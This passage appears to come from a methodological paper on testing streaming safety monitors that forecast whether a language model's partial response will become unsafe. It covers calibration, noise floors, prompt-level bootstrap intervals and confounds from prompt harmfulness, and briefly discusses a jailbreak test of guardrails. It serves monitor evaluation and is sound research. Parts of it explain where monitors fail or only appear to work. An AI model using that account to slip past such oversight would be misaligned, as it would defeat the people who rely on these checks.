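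Putting the observed rates into Ushio and colleagues' formula gives much too high an estimate of the ceiling when there are few rollouts per prefix. If every prefix had a true rate of 0.12, no score could do better than 0.5. But the observed rates from eight rollouts would still differ by chance, and the formula would give 0.79 because it doesn't correct for those differences. It is sounder to estimate the ceiling from a random sample of the prefixes, with a hundred or more rollouts on each.

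### Calibration

The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. The outcome can be a single rollout, which is 0 or 1, or the observed rate over $R$ rollouts. For independent rollouts, the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}\,(s-\hat V)^2 = \mathbb{E}\,(s-V)^2 + \frac{v}{R},$$

where $v$ is the average of $V(1-V)$ over the prefixes. The first term is the forecaster's own error. The second is the *noise floor*, which remains even if every forecast is exactly right. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, prove the case of a single outcome for a related forecast, the chance that a model answers a given question correctly.

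The *expected calibration error* (ECE) compares averages. It divides the prefixes into groups by score, usually ten intervals of equal width, and computes

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\,\left|\bar s_g - \bar V_g\right|,$$

where $n_g$ is the number of prefixes in group $g$, $\bar s_g$ their average score and $\bar V_g$ their average observed rate. With enough prefixes, a perfect forecast has an ECE of about 0. But as Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, point out, so does a forecaster that always gives the average rate. ECE can also miss a reversed ranking. If prefixes with a rate of 0.02 score 0.08 and equally many prefixes with a rate of 0.08 score 0.02, all of them fall in the lowest interval and their errors cancel.

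The table compares the perfect forecaster from the example with one that always says 0.25, the average rate.

| Measure | Perfect forecast | Constant forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, eight rollouts | 0.75 | undefined |
| AUROC on single rollouts | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Brier score on single rollouts | 0.165 | 0.188 |
| Brier score on the rate from eight rollouts | 0.021 | 0.043 |
| Brier score on the true rate | 0 | 0.023 |
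| ECE in a large test | 0 | 0 |

When forecasts are scored against single rollouts, even knowing every unsafe rate exactly improves the Brier score by only 12% over the constant forecast. A small improvement can therefore be the largest one possible.

*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) studies process reward models, which score partial solutions to reasoning problems, and reports two variants of these measures. One is a version of ECE that weights every interval equally, however few cases it holds. The other is a version of the Brier score that penalises only overestimates of success. Equal weights would suit safety scores, since high scores are rare and matter most, but each interval would need enough prefixes for a stable average. The Brier variant would have to penalise only underestimates of the unsafe rate, because those are the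 dangerous errors here.

### Recalibration on held-out prompts

A monitor can rank prefixes perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Suppose it gave 0.91 to the prefixes with an unsafe rate of 0.1 and 0.94 to those with a rate of 0.4. Its Brier score against the true rates would be 0.47, compared with 0.023 for the constant forecast. Replacing 0.91 with 0.1 and 0.94 with 0.4 would reduce its Brier score to 0.

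*Recalibration* means learning such a replacement from data. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every score by one number. Isotonic regression fits the best rule that never decreases as the score rises. Temperature scaling keeps the prefixes in the same order, and isotonic regression can change the order only by creating ties, so neither can fix a poor ranking.

Recalibration can greatly reduce forecast error. Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether it could answer each question in a set from the AIME mathematics competition, and used the probability of "Yes" as the forecast. They compared this forecast with the share of correct answers among 100 samples. Fitting an isotonic regression on separate training questions reduced the Brier score from 0.473 to 0.090.

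Temperature scaling is often too simple. The weighted losses described earlier can divide the odds of every forecast by roughly the same number. If that number is five, a score of 0.5 should be corrected to 0.83, but temperature scaling leaves it at 0.5. Adding a constant to the log-odds corrects this error. Park and colleagues found temperature scaling inadequate for process reward models and instead retrained the output layer on rollouts.

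Recalibration does not help if the scores hardly vary. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares two guard models for images and text. Scaling with a single temperature reduced the ECE from 4.3% to 1.5% for the model that outputs only a label. The other model writes out its reasoning first, and 99.8% of its scores were practically 0 or 1, which leaves almost nothing to adjust.

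The recalibration rule needs to be fitted and tested on different prompts, because otherwise it can learn how often continuations for a particular prompt turn unsafe. A fair procedure splits the prompts at random, fits the rule on one half, and measures the Brier score and ECE on the other half before and after recalibration. The results before recalibration show whether the score is already a probability, and the results afterward show whether a simple correction would make it one for this model, judge, temperature and mix of prompts.

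Calibration matters most near the threshold at which a guardrail acts. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* proves a version of this for medicine. It shows that a risk score gives the greatest net benefit of all its recalibrated versions at a treatment threshold only if it is calibrated at that threshold. A low overall ECE doesn't guarantee calibration near the guardrail's threshold, because most prefixes score far below any sensible threshold.

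### Intervals that keep prompts together

Rollouts from the same prefix are not independent evidence, because they share that prefix's unsafe rate. Prefixes of the same prompt are not independent either. Standard formulas for confidence intervals are for independent samples, so they give intervals that are too narrow here.

Suppose a score group has 50 prefixes with eight rollouts each. Half the prefixes have a true unsafe rate of 0.1 and half have 0.4, so the average is 0.25. Treating the 400 rollouts as independent gives a 95% interval of about ±0.04. Allowing for the differences between prefixes widens it to ±0.06. If the 50 prefixes come from only ten prompts, and all prefixes of a prompt have the same rate, the interval is ±0.10.

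*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, cites a finding that standard errors can more than triple when they account for repeated sampling of the same item. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts prompts instead of responses when a result's individual verdicts are no longer available. For a rate measured on 670 responses to 52 prompts, it computes the interval as if there were only 52 observations.

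With the individual verdicts at hand, the *cluster bootstrap* works for every measure in this section. *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation* describes it for the AUROC of a diagnostic test with several samples per pig. Applied to prefixes, the steps are:

1. From the $K$ prompts in the test, draw $K$ at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
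2. For each drawn prompt, take all its prefixes with their scores and rollouts.
3. Recompute the group rates, rank correlation, AUROC, Brier score and ECE on this new dataset.
4. Repeat at least 1,000 times and take the middle 95% of the values for each measure.

To compare two monitors, one computes the difference in their performance on each resample. Each resample uses the same prompts for both monitors, so much of the variation between prompts cancels.

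Another version, the hierarchical bootstrap, also resamples within each cluster, and *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) describes it as more conservative. Neither version works well with few prompts. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) resampled 20 items, each with 84 responses, and discarded 26 of 1,000 resamples in its analysis of harmful compliance because the statistical model could not be fitted to them. A forecasting test can fail similarly. If only three of 20 prompts ever lead to unsafe rollouts, about 4% of the resamples will contain none of the three, which leaves the AUROC undefined.

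### ProbGuard's forecasts

Most guardrail papers report none of these measures against rollouts. *ProbGuard* does report calibration against the fraction of 16 rollouts per prefix that are unsafe. Its model is trained to predict that same fraction.

ProbGuard reads the prompt and the monitored model's next-token probabilities. At each step, it takes the 50 most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. It converts each token into a vector from its own vocabulary and averages the vectors, weighted by probability, which gives one vector per generated token. If "However" had a 40% chance and "First" had 60%, the vector for that step combines both in those proportions, whichever word the model wrote. As described, the input contains no direct record of the token drawn at each step. Earlier tokens can be inferred indirectly from the probabilities that follow them, but the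 last token cannot, because no probabilities follow it.

The main version of ProbGuard is a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B. It was trained on 3,000 harmful prompts and prefixes of 5 to 15 tokens, using the same cross-entropy loss for fractional targets as StreamGuard. The test used 1,000 other prompts from each of three safety datasets: PKU-SafeRLHF (PKU below), WildGuard and S-Eval. Llama 3 8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B generated the prefixes. The paper doesn't mention checking that the prefixes were still safe, though ten tokens leave little room for harmful content.

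Huang and colleagues compared ProbGuard with 13 other methods. The table shows the results after ten tokens, with the best competitor chosen separately for each measure and each row.

| Monitored model | Prompts | Brier, ProbGuard | Brier, best competitor | ECE, ProbGuard | ECE, best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | PKU | 0.014 | 0.115 | 0.025 | 0.098 |
| Qwen3-8B | WildGuard | 0.022 | 0.117 | 0.026 | 0.100 |
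| Qwen3-8B | S-Eval | 0.056 | 0.211 | 0.054 | 0.119 |
| Llama 3 8B | PKU | 0.023 | 0.088 | 0.028 | 0.108 |
| Llama 3 8B | WildGuard | 0.033 | 0.084 | 0.047 | 0.124 |
| Llama 3 8B | S-Eval | 0.069 | 0.134 | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| Gemma 2 9B | PKU | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.009 |
| Gemma 2 9B | WildGuard | 0.012 | 0.039 | 0.013 | 0.029 |
| Gemma 2 9B | S-Eval | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.035 | 0.060 |

ProbGuard has the lowest Brier score in all nine settings. On Llama 3 and S-Eval, however, ShieldHead, a competitor that reads hidden states, has a slightly lower ECE, contrary to the abstract's claim that ProbGuard has the best calibration in all nine. Qwen3Guard-Stream is the best competitor on average. For Qwen3-8B on PKU, its Brier score is 0.1151, compared with ProbGuard's 0.0141. ProbGuard's forecasts also stayed accurate at 20 tokens, beyond the lengths in its training, with a Brier score of 0.0157.

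These results show that a monitor trained on rollouts can forecast the unsafe rate quite accurately from ten tokens. They are much weaker evidence about the competitors, most of which were trained to classify text as safe or unsafe rather than to predict what share of continuations would turn unsafe. ProbGuard was trained for exactly this prediction task, on the same three datasets and with the same judge. Huang and colleagues also did not recalibrate the competitors.

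A constant forecast of 0.5 never has a Brier score above 0.25. For Qwen3-8B on PKU, eight of the 13 competitors have Brier scores worse than that, and a linear probe reaches 0.55. The safety scores these methods produce are clearly not probabilities of an unsafe ending. They could still rank prefixes well, like the monitor that gave 0.91 and 0.94, but Huang and colleagues don't report a rank correlation or an AUROC, which would show whether they do.

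Their test with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safety training) also suggests that better calibration doesn't always make a score more useful. Each method read ten tokens from Qwen3-8B and could then stop the response. Without a guardrail, an average of 54% of attacks succeeded on one set of requests and 38% on another. ProbGuard reduced the average over both sets to 0.75%. The best competitor was Llama Guard 3, at 2.4%, although its Brier score on PKU was 0.40. Qwen3Guard-Stream had the best Brier score of the competitors on PKU but let through 9.4% of attacks. The comparison doesn't include how many harmless responses each method stopped, so some of the difference may come from some methods stopping responses more often.

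### The noise floor and the constant forecast

The number of rollouts limits how low ProbGuard's Brier score could go. Huang and colleagues report no noise floor, but their comparison of rollout budgets fits an average $V(1-V)$ of about 0.09 for Qwen3-8B on PKU. By that estimate, a perfect forecaster would score about $0.09/16$, or 0.006.

ProbGuard's 0.0141 is therefore closer to perfect than it looks. Subtracting the floor leaves about 0.0085, a typical error of nine percentage points in the rate. For Qwen3Guard-Stream, it leaves 0.109, a typical error of 33 points. ProbGuard's score for Gemma 2 on PKU, 0.0043, is below 0.006 only because Gemma's rates there are closer to 0 or 1, which lowers the floor.

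Any test with at least two rollouts per prefix can estimate its own floor by averaging

$$\frac{\hat V(1-\hat V)}{R-1}$$

over the prefixes. Dividing by $R-1$ instead of $R$ corrects for the fact that the observed rates make the rollouts look slightly less variable than they are. The estimate covers only the randomness of sampling and doesn't include a judge's systematic errors.

Huang and colleagues also don't report the Brier score of a constant forecast. For Qwen3-8B on PKU, it should be roughly between 0.08 and 0.17. The variance of a 0-or-1 verdict is at most 0.25. Variance within prefixes accounts for about 0.09, which leaves at most 0.16 between prefixes, and adding the noise floor of 0.006 gives the upper limit. The lower limit comes from a version of the guardrail trained on hidden states, which had a Brier score of 0.089 and an ECE of only 0.029. A forecast with so little calibration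 error can hardly score much worse than the constant forecast, so the constant's Brier score must be at least about 0.08.

Qwen3Guard-Stream's 0.115 falls inside this range, so its raw score may be no better than always predicting the average rate. ProbGuard's 0.014 is far below the range. This is stronger evidence for ProbGuard's forecast than its lead over competitors built for another task.

### What to report

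A forecasting test should report at least the following:

- **Groups:** the number of prompts, prefixes and rollouts in each score group, with its average score and its unsafe rate.
- **Intervals:** a 95% interval for every result, from resampling whole prompts.
- **Ranking:** the rank correlation and the AUROC on single rollouts, with an estimate of the best possible AUROC.
- **Calibration:** the Brier score and ECE on held-out prompts, before and after recalibration, for every monitor in the comparison.
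- **Noise floor:** the Brier score that a perfect forecaster would get with the same number of rollouts.
- **Constant forecast:** the Brier score of a forecaster that always gives the average rate from the recalibration prompts.

Other people could compute almost all of this from a published table with one row per rollout, listing the prompt, prefix, score and verdict.

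## Separating the forecast from the harmfulness of the prompt

Even if every prefix is truly safe, a score can rank prefixes from different prompts well just by being higher after riskier prompts, without containing any information about the response.

Suppose the film chatbot gets two kinds of question. General questions such as "Is it worth watching?" lead to a spoiler in 2% of rollouts, and questions about the ending do so in 40%. The 40% averages two equal groups of safe prefixes. One group is moving towards a polite refusal and has a rate of 10%, while the other has a rate of 70%. The monitor gives higher scores after questions about the ending. Its scores also vary with the wording of the response, but this variation is unrelated to whether a spoiler follows. Within any single prompt, the correlation between score and rate is therefore zero, apart from chance.

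The table sorts 1,000 such prefixes by score into five equal groups.

| Score group | After general questions | After questions about the ending | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 198 | 2 | 0.02 |
| Second | 190 | 10 | 0.04 |
| Third | 176 | 24 | 0.07 |
| Fourth | 136 | 64 | 0.14 |
| Highest | 50 | 150 | 0.31 |

The unsafe rate rises about thirteenfold from the lowest group to the highest. Using the five groups as scores gives an AUROC of 0.76 on single rollouts, which would look respectable in a published test. The AUROC among questions about the ending alone is 0.50, which is chance level.

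The covariance between the score $s$ and the rate $V$ splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(s,V) = \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Cov}(s,V \mid x)\big] + \operatorname{Cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[s \mid x],\, \mathbb{E}[V \mid x]\big).$$

The first term is the covariance between score and rate among prefixes of the same prompt $x$, averaged over prompts. The second is the covariance between the prompts' average scores and their average rates. In the example, the first term is zero, so the whole curve comes from the second.

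### The same response after two prompts

Scores from real guardrails depend on the prompt, even when the guardrails are supposed to rate only the response. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) paired each of 250 safe responses first with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one, and asked eight text-based guard models to classify the response both times. A guard that judged only the response should have given nearly the same answer each time.

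| Guard model | Increase in unsafe probability | Increase in unsafe verdicts (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0.386 | 42.4 |
| WildGuard | 0.292 | 30.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.206 | 20.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.138 | 13.2 |
| Granite Guardian | 0.122 | 14.0 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0.099 | 6.0 |
| NemoGuard | 0.019 | 0.4 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.008 | 0.0 |

LLaDA-Guard, Lek and colleagues' own model, compares how well the words of the response fit the labels "safe" and "unsafe" instead of predicting a verdict. NemoGuard and ShieldGemma use separate instructions for rating prompts and responses, which probably explains why the change hardly affects them.

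These responses are complete, so the increases can't be forecasts. A few may be justified, because an answer like "Yes, that would work" can become harmful when the question changes. But such cases are unlikely to account for 42 percentage points.

A judge that mislabels more safe responses after harmful prompts can create the false forecast described earlier. Qwen3Guard, which has the largest increase in the table, was the judge for StreamGuard's training targets. Refusals are probably easier to recognise as safe than the average response in this test, so the error in a real rollout test may be smaller.

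A similar experiment could test forecasts by putting the same neutral opening, such as "There are a few things to know first", after a safe prompt and an unsafe one, scoring both, and sampling rollouts from each. If the score and the unsafe rate are both 0.3 higher after the unsafe prompt, the monitor is using the prompt correctly. If the score is 0.3 higher but the rate is only 0.02 higher, the score overstates the prompt's effect.

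### A prompt-only baseline

The weakest remedy is to measure how well the prompt alone predicts the unsafe rate, and then how much the score on the prefix adds. In the film example, a predictor given only the kind of question reaches an AUROC of 0.85, while the monitor reaches 0.76. Combining the two would not improve on 0.85, even though a perfect forecast would reach 0.90.

In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) measured how much classifiers learn from the prompt alone and how quickly the response adds to that. Seven open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families answered the same 6,000 prompts. A language model labelled 3.66% of the 41,944 usable responses harmful. Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned five classifiers on prompts with full responses, then tested them on prompts with 0% to 100% of the response,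 in steps of 10%.

They report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which averages the share of alarms that are correct over all thresholds. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and about 0.036 for a random one on this test set. The last column is the first number divided by the second.

| Classifier | AUPRC, prompt only | AUPRC, full response | Share reached with the prompt alone |
|---|---|---|---|
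| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.444 | 0.683 | 65% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.459 | 0.646 | 71% |
| WildGuard | 0.379 | 0.685 | 55% |
| LAYA | 0.510 | 0.706 | 72% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.052 | 0.885 | 6% |

The classifiers reached about 85 to 95% of their full performance after 30% of the response, but four of the five had already reached 55 to 72% before the response began. The result at 30% is therefore weaker evidence of early forecasting than it appears.

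Llama Guard 3 appears to be the exception, since its AUPRC rose from 0.05 with the prompt alone to about 0.78 after 30% of the response. The other four classifiers reached 0.38 to 0.51 on the same prompts, so its low starting point doesn't show that the prompts contain little information. None of the five had been trained on prompts alone, and Llama Guard 3 seems to perform especially badly without a response. Comparing a monitor only with its own performance on the prompt alone can therefore greatly exaggerate how much information the response adds. A better baseline is the best available predictor trained only on prompts.

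Using seven models also makes the prompt look less informative than it would be for one model. Only 509 of the prompts led to any harmful response, and on average three of the seven models responded harmfully to each of these. Even if a classifier identified all 509 prompts perfectly and flagged every response to them, only 43% of the flagged responses would be harmful. Part of what a classifier learns from the response may be which model is writing, since the Gemma models gave harmful responses 5.6% of the time and the Llama models 2.1%.

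Two other features of the study make it hard to interpret as a forecasting test. Mishra and colleagues did not check that the partial responses were still safe, so some of the gain at 30% may come from detecting content that was already unsafe. They also cut each response at a percentage of its final length. Refusals are usually short, so 30% of a refusal might be 20 tokens while 30% of a harmful answer is 200. The prefix length therefore contains information about the ending that a live monitor would not have.

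In a rollout test, a more direct baseline is the unsafe rate among perhaps 32 responses sampled from the bare prompt. This measures how this particular model reacts to the prompt, but the estimate is noisy. If two prompts have true rates of 0.1 and 0.3 but happen to get the same estimate, the baseline predicts the same rate for both, and a score that only distinguishes the prompts will still appear to improve the forecast.

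### Comparing similar prompts

A stronger remedy is to compare prefixes only within groups that share a data source, topic and prefix length. The source matters because datasets often differ in style as well as in harmfulness. In Mishra and colleagues' collection, all 1,224 prompts from Chatbot Arena (a site where people chat with language models) count as benign, and all 520 from AdvBench (a set of harmful instructions) count as malicious. A classifier could separate these prompts by style alone. Any sample drawn from several datasets, as SingProbe's is, could have the same problem.

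Grouping prefixes by their opening phrase, such as "Sure, here is" or "I'm sorry", is also useful, but it tests something different because the phrase is part of the response, not the prompt. If "Sure, here is" usually leads to harm, a score based partly on that phrase has real predictive value, and grouping by phrase excludes that value from the result. A study should therefore report results with and without this grouping to show how much of the forecast depends on a few stock phrases.

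Grouping prefixes by several features quickly makes the groups too small. Four sources, ten topics, four lengths and three kinds of opening make 480 groups, so a sample of 500 prefixes would average about one per group. Even in a large group, the prompts still differ. "How do locks work?" and "How do I open my neighbour's lock without leaving marks?" are both about locks, but a model will probably respond to them very differently.

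### Several prefixes of the same prompt

Comparing prefixes of the same prompt removes every difference between prompts, including those nobody has thought of. Let $s_{ij}$ be the score of prefix $j$ of prompt $i$, and $\hat V_{ij}$ its observed unsafe rate. *Centring* subtracts each prompt's averages:

$$\tilde s_{ij} = s_{ij} - \bar s_i, \qquad \tilde V_{ij} = \hat V_{ij} - \bar V_i.$$

The within-prompt correlation is

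$$r_W = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \tilde s_{ij}\,\tilde V_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \tilde s_{ij}^{\,2}\;\sum_{i,j} \tilde V_{ij}^{\,2}}}.$$

A prefix that scores 0.1 above its prompt's average and also has an above-average unsafe rate contributes positively, whether the prompt's average score is 0.2 or 0.8.

Converting the scores to log-odds before centring them is usually better. After a very harmful prompt, all the scores may lie between 0.97 and 0.99. Without the conversion, differences this small would have almost no effect compared with the differences at milder prompts. In log-odds, the gap between 0.97 and 0.99 is about as large as the gap between 0.10 and 0.25.

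Centring also removes a judge's general strictness towards a prompt. It doesn't remove differences among prefixes of the same prompt, such as length or a harmful sentence the annotators missed. The prefixes should therefore all have the same number of tokens and come from different responses, and they still need the safety checks described earlier.

A shuffling test shows whether the within-prompt correlation could be due to chance:

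1. Compute $r_W$ from the real data.
2. For each prompt, reassign its scores to its prefixes at random, leaving the unsafe rates where they are.
3. Recompute $r_W$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 10,000 times, and count how often the shuffled value is at least as high as the real one.

If only 20 of the 10,000 shuffles match or exceed the real value, chance is an unlikely explanation.

The same shuffles show how much of the pooled AUROC comes from differences between prompts. Each score stays with its prompt, so shuffling removes only the information about individual prefixes. If the pooled AUROC is 0.85 with the real scores and averages 0.80 after shuffling, that information adds only 0.05. In the film example, shuffling would leave the AUROC at about 0.76.

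### What 100 prompts can detect

A manageable test could use 100 prompts, five safe prefixes per prompt and eight rollouts per prefix, for a total of 4,000 responses to judge. Its statistical power depends mainly on how many prompts have mixed outcomes. A prompt that the model always refuses contributes nothing to $r_W$, because all its prefixes have an unsafe rate of zero.

Suppose 70 of the prompts never lead to an unsafe ending, and the other 30 have an average rate of 0.40. The overall rate is then 0.12, as in the SingProbe test, and 30% is close to the 18 to 28% of prompts that received mixed verdicts in Larsen's experiment. Suppose also that the true rates of prefixes of the same prompt have a standard deviation of 0.2. Their variance is 0.04, and the average variance of a single verdict is $0.40 \times 0.60 - 0.04 = 0.20$. With eight rollouts, the noise in each observed rate has a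 variance of 0.025, so a true correlation $r$ shrinks to

$$r\,\sqrt{\frac{0.04}{0.04 + 0.025}} \approx 0.78\,r.$$

Centring removes one degree of freedom per prompt, which leaves $30 \times 4 = 120$ independent comparisons and a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{120}$, or 0.09. An 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level requires an expected correlation of 2.8 standard errors, or 0.26, and therefore a true correlation of at least 0.33.

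The table shows how changes to the design affect this limit.

| Design | Rollouts | Smallest true correlation it would usually detect |
|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts, 5 prefixes, 8 rollouts | 4,000 | 0.33 |
| 16 rollouts per prefix | 8,000 | 0.29 |
| 200 prompts | 8,000 | 0.23 |
| 10 prefixes per prompt | 8,000 | 0.22 |
| 100 prompts chosen for mixed outcomes | 4,000 plus a pilot | 0.18 |

Choosing prompts with mixed outcomes is the most efficient improvement. With the proportions above, sampling eight responses to each of about 330 bare prompts would find roughly 100 suitable ones and would take about 2,700 extra rollouts. The test itself should use new rollouts. Its result would apply to borderline prompts, where a forecast is also most useful.

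The basic design can detect a moderately good forecast but not a weak one. An observed correlation of zero would be compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.23, and reliably detecting a correlation of 0.1 would take more than 1,000 prompts. The design also can't identify which individual prompts the score works for, because a correlation among only five prefixes has to be about 0.88 to be significant.

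Even an excellent monitor can fail the test if prefixes of the same prompt hardly differ in risk. If their true unsafe rates had a standard deviation of 0.05 instead of 0.2, the true correlation would have to be about 0.92 to be detectable. Interpreting a null result therefore requires an estimate of how much the true rates vary within prompts. A rough estimate is the observed variance among prefixes of the same prompt minus the variance expected from rollout noise.

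### Forecasts from the first token

The most impressive early forecasts use hidden states at the start of a response, where almost all the information comes from the prompt. If two responses to the same prompt start with the same token, a probe on that token's hidden state must give both the same score, even if one becomes a refusal and the other a harmful answer.

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied four models that write out their reasoning before answering. They trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the first reasoning token to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal. With harmful and benign prompts pooled, the probe reached AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.97. The paper emphasises a lower range, 0.84 to 0.95, which probably comes from scoring the harmful and benign prompts separately. Such a drop would be expected if part of the pooled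 result came from telling harmful prompts from benign ones.

A classifier that saw only the first token itself had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.60. For Olmo-3-7B-Think the AUROC was exactly 0.500, which suggests that this model always begins its reasoning with the same word. If so, its probe gives every response to a given prompt the same score and cannot distinguish between them, despite an AUROC of 0.95.

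Ri and colleagues collected data that could support a within-prompt test. For each prompt they sampled eight reasoning traces, cut each trace at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length, and generated eight final answers from every cut. They measured disagreement among the eight answers as $4q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share that were refusals. This is 0 if all eight agree and 1 if they split evenly. Average disagreement was already below 0.2 after 20% of the reasoning.

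This low disagreement has two possible explanations. The prompt may determine the outcome, so that all eight traces lead to the same kind of answer. Or the outcome may depend on the trace and already be fixed after the first fifth, with some traces leading to refusal and others to compliance. Only in the second case could a monitor predict which traces of the same prompt will lead to refusal. Comparing refusal rates among the eight traces of each prompt would distinguish the two explanations, but the paper reports only the disagreement after a fixed cut.

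In another experiment, they looked for places where the reasoning changed from leaning towards refusal to leaning towards compliance, or the reverse. They cut the reasoning before and after each change and generated 100 final answers from each cut. Depending on the model, 71 to 92% of the changes had no statistically significant effect on the refusal rate. Most of the rest moved it in the direction the text suggested, so the chance of refusal can change during a trace. These results don't translate directly into unsafe rates, because complying with a benign request is safe.

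ForeSight, a system by Wang and colleagues, reads the hidden state after the first token of an ordinary response. It selects the most informative parts of the state in each layer, averages those that behave alike, and passes the result to a small neural network. For a given prompt, its forecast can change only if the first token changes, for example from "I" to "Sure". The forecast may still be useful, because the first word sometimes determines whether a response becomes a refusal.

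The reported scores are less reliable than they look. ForeSight's best F1 for Qwen3-8B, averaged over safe and harmful responses, was 83.06 on the HarmEval dataset. That score and the reported accuracies are consistent with a test set of 94 responses, only one of them harmful, in which ForeSight flagged the harmful response and one safe one.

Wang and colleagues also argue that the first token adds information beyond the prompt, because their classifier did worse on the hidden state just before that token. But they trained the classifier on states after the token and didn't retrain it for the earlier state, so the mismatch may explain some of the drop. Their error analysis shows some reliance on the prompt, since one group of false alarms consists of sensitive prompts followed by safe or evasive answers.

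The ForeSight experiment closest to a within-prompt test used 25 HarmEval prompts to which Llama 3.1 8B had given harmful responses, and resampled the first token whenever ForeSight's score was high. This produced a low-scoring token for 21 of the prompts, and 17 of the final responses were safe. However, some new responses would have been safe without ForeSight. If these prompts had an average unsafe rate of 0.5, ordinary resampling would give about 12 safe responses out of 25. A control with randomly chosen first tokens would show how much the score contributed.

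Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, separated the effect of the prompt from the model's likely reaction to it. One of their probes estimates whether the request is harmful, and another whether the model will comply. The probability of an unsafe response is the product:

$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = p_{\text{harmful request}} \times p_{\text{compliance}}.$$

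Before the first token, Han and colleagues' probes on the last few layers of Llama 3.1 8B reached F1 scores above 85%. As the response began, the probe for compliance improved, but the probe for harmful requests became much worse. They therefore combined the request probe's reading from before the response with the compliance probe's later reading. The combined forecast rose above 90% after three tokens.

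This split would make a within-prompt test easier to interpret. The prompt's harmfulness is the same for every response to it, so only the estimate of compliance can explain differences between those responses. Han and colleagues measured how well the probes classified responses across prompts. How well the compliance probe ranks different partial responses to the same prompt is still an open question.

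### When using the prompt is legitimate

A defender of a safety score can reply that a forecast should use the prompt, because the conditional unsafe rate $V(x, y_{\le t})$ depends on both the prompt and the response so far, and a monitor in use normally has access to both. If questions about the ending lead to spoilers twenty times as often as general questions, a monitor that ignored the question would make worse forecasts.

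This reply is correct, and it is enough to defend the ranking claim, which is only that the score rises with the unsafe rate across safe prefixes, wherever the information comes from. But the size of the effect depends on the mix of prompts. A monitor that only recognises questions about the ending would rank prefixes well on a site with both kinds of question, but no better than chance on a site where everyone asks about the ending.

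A score can be a calibrated probability even if it depends only on the prompt. A monitor that gives 0.02 after every general question and 0.40 after every question about the ending is calibrated, because those are the observed rates of unsafe continuations at each score. Its forecasts are less precise than they could be. A real score's calibration still has to be measured, and how harmful a prompt looks is a poor guide to the right values. In Mishra and colleagues' data, at least 93% of the responses to prompts labelled malicious were safe.

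The reply does not support the within-prompt claim, which requires differences among responses to the same prompt. It also does not establish that the probe captures information beyond the text, because a text classifier can use the prompt too. A probe might still predict this model's response to the prompt better than such a classifier, but testing that would require a separate comparison.

A forecast that depends only on the prompt is available before the response begins, so checking it once then would work as well as scoring every token. In the film example, such a forecast is 0.40 for both the prefix with a true rate of 0.10 and the one with a true rate of 0.70. Any threshold therefore stops both responses or lets both continue. Stopping only the riskier one requires a score that differs between them.

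## Whether hidden states tell more than the visible text

Papers on probes often suggest that hidden states contain information about the coming text that the visible text lacks. Taken literally, this can't be true. The prompt, the prefix and the model's weights $\theta$ determine every hidden state. Once the sampling settings are fixed, they also determine the probability of every continuation, and therefore the conditional unsafe rate:

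$$h_t = f_\theta(x, y_{\le t}), \qquad V = V_\theta(x, y_{\le t}).$$

Anyone who knows the weights and the text could compute the hidden state, so seeing it would not change their forecast:

$$P(J=1 \mid x, y_{\le t}, h_t) = P(J=1 \mid x, y_{\le t}) = V.$$

A probe may even receive less information than the text contains. The model computes later tokens from its states at all earlier tokens, whereas a probe usually reads the states of one token at a time. The probe in the *SingProbe Technical Report* joins the states of several layers, but it also reads one token at a time.

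The argument holds only if "the text" includes everything the model processed. For example, the film chatbot's system prompt might allow subscribers to hear endings. That instruction affects the hidden states, but a text classifier given only the question and the response doesn't have it.

In practice, hidden states can still help, because they come from the model that will write the continuation and already encode much of what a classifier would have to learn to extract from the text. Suppose one model names the murderer in 70% of its continuations of "in the last scene she", and another does so in 10%. A text classifier trained equally on both models' continuations would learn to predict 40%, just as StreamGuard learns the average of its four models. A probe on the first model's hidden states could learn to predict 70%. But a text classifier trained only on the first model's continuations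 could learn this too, so predicting a specific model's behavior doesn't require hidden states.

The remaining advantage of hidden states is that a small classifier can extract information from them more easily than from the text. A linear probe with a few thousand parameters starts from the output of a computation that uses billions, while a text classifier of the same size can do little more than count words.

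### A fair comparison

The text classifier should be trained on the same prefixes and rollout targets as the probe, with the same system prompt and conversation as input. Matching the two in capacity is harder, because counting trainable parameters leaves out the computation the monitored model has already done to produce its hidden states. One solution is to run a different language model of similar size on the same text and train an identical probe on its hidden states. If that probe predicts the monitored model's unsafe rate equally well, the advantage comes from processing the text with a large model, and the monitored model's own hidden states aren't needed. A fully fine-tuned text model is also worth including, to show how well a strong model can predict the unsafe rate from the text.

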